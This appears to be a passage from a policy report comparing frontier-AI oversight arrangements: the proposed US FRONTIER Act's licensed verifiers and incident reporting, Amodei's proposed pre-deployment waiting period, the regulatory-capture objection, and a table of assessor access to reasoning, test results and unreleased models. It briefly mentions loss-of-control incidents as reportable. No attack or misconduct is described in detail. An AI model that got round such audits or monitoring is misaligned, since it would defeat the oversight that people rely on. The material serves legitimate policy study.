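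The bill would give companies less control over the findings than they have now. They would still pay their verifier, but would choose it from a list of organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would send each report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't keep an unfavourable one from the department. The report would have to describe any important limits on access. Within 30 days the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a reason for each kind of redaction, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

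Companies could still remove trade secrets, so Anthropic might have been able to withhold much of the same evidence from METR's November assessment, but federal officials could have read the full version. Anthropic refused to let the British House of Commons committee read it.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is also wider than California's. Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours. The report would have been confidential, so if OpenAI hadn't disclosed the attack, the public would have learned about it only through anonymised yearly totals.

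Two features of the bill would limit what it revealed about planning. The first is delay. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and companies would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. That makes about 18 months even if the department licensed someone on the day it finished the rules. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of

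$$2^{18/3.6} = 2^5 = 32$$

in that time. Reports would then be due at least every six months, during which the length would roughly triple. A verifier would have to send an extra report within seven days of deciding that new abilities had invalidated an earlier conclusion, which should help if it is watching closely.

The other is the computing-power threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that a threshold can screen models but can't define risk, because more efficient methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If developers could match a model that needed $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations using a third as many, the bill wouldn't cover the new model, however well it planned. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, which seems backwards because efficiency gains call for a lower one.

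The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties in the same areas. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. The Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026).

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

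### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation for frontier developers. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

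The waiting period would give evaluators time they now lack. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took 77 days, which would just fit within the period. Its review of Anthropic's July models appeared after 113 days, which would have been too late.

The table compares what an assessor could see under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Raw reasoning | Internal test results | Unreleased models | What the public would learn |
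|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Probably, if the Commission asks | Yes, if the Commission asks | Doubtful if only staff use them | Nothing guaranteed |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes for monitoring after release; otherwise where "appropriate" | Where "appropriate" | Yes, if the company plans to release them | A summary, where necessary |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No right to see it | No right to see them | No right to test them | The company's own summary of its risk assessments |
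| White House accord (voluntary) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though the controls cover training | Nothing guaranteed |
| Federal review (voluntary) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Nothing so far |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably | Yes | Yes, including those in internal use | A summary and a redacted report |
| Amodei's proposal | Probably, for evaluators inside the company | Probably | Probably | Key findings, if the law followed Amodei's September essay |

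David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry's leading companies shape the rules for their own benefit, often by making it costly for others to compete. CGTN (2026) quotes an earlier post, from late May, in which Sacks called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

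Audits do burden small companies more. A $1 million audit takes 2% of revenue at a company with $50 million in revenue, and 0.02% at one with $5 billion. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem, because a company needs an auditor only if it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI. A start-up that trained a frontier model but spent less than that would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, which is much cheaper.

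Large companies can also gain from voluntary arrangements. The six that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and their smaller rivals are not included. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports complaints from smaller developers about the unpublished federal framework. The large companies took part in the White House meeting that produced the review criteria, but a smaller company that hasn't seen the criteria can't prepare for a review.

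Amodei's waiting period would mostly slow the leaders, since only they have models strong enough to trigger it. Sacks's objection is stronger against the power to block training, which officials could use to stop a challenger from catching up, especially if the leading companies had helped define which training is risky. The objection is much weaker against outside testing, because letting an evaluator read a company's test results and its models' reasoning doesn't prevent anyone else from building a competing model.
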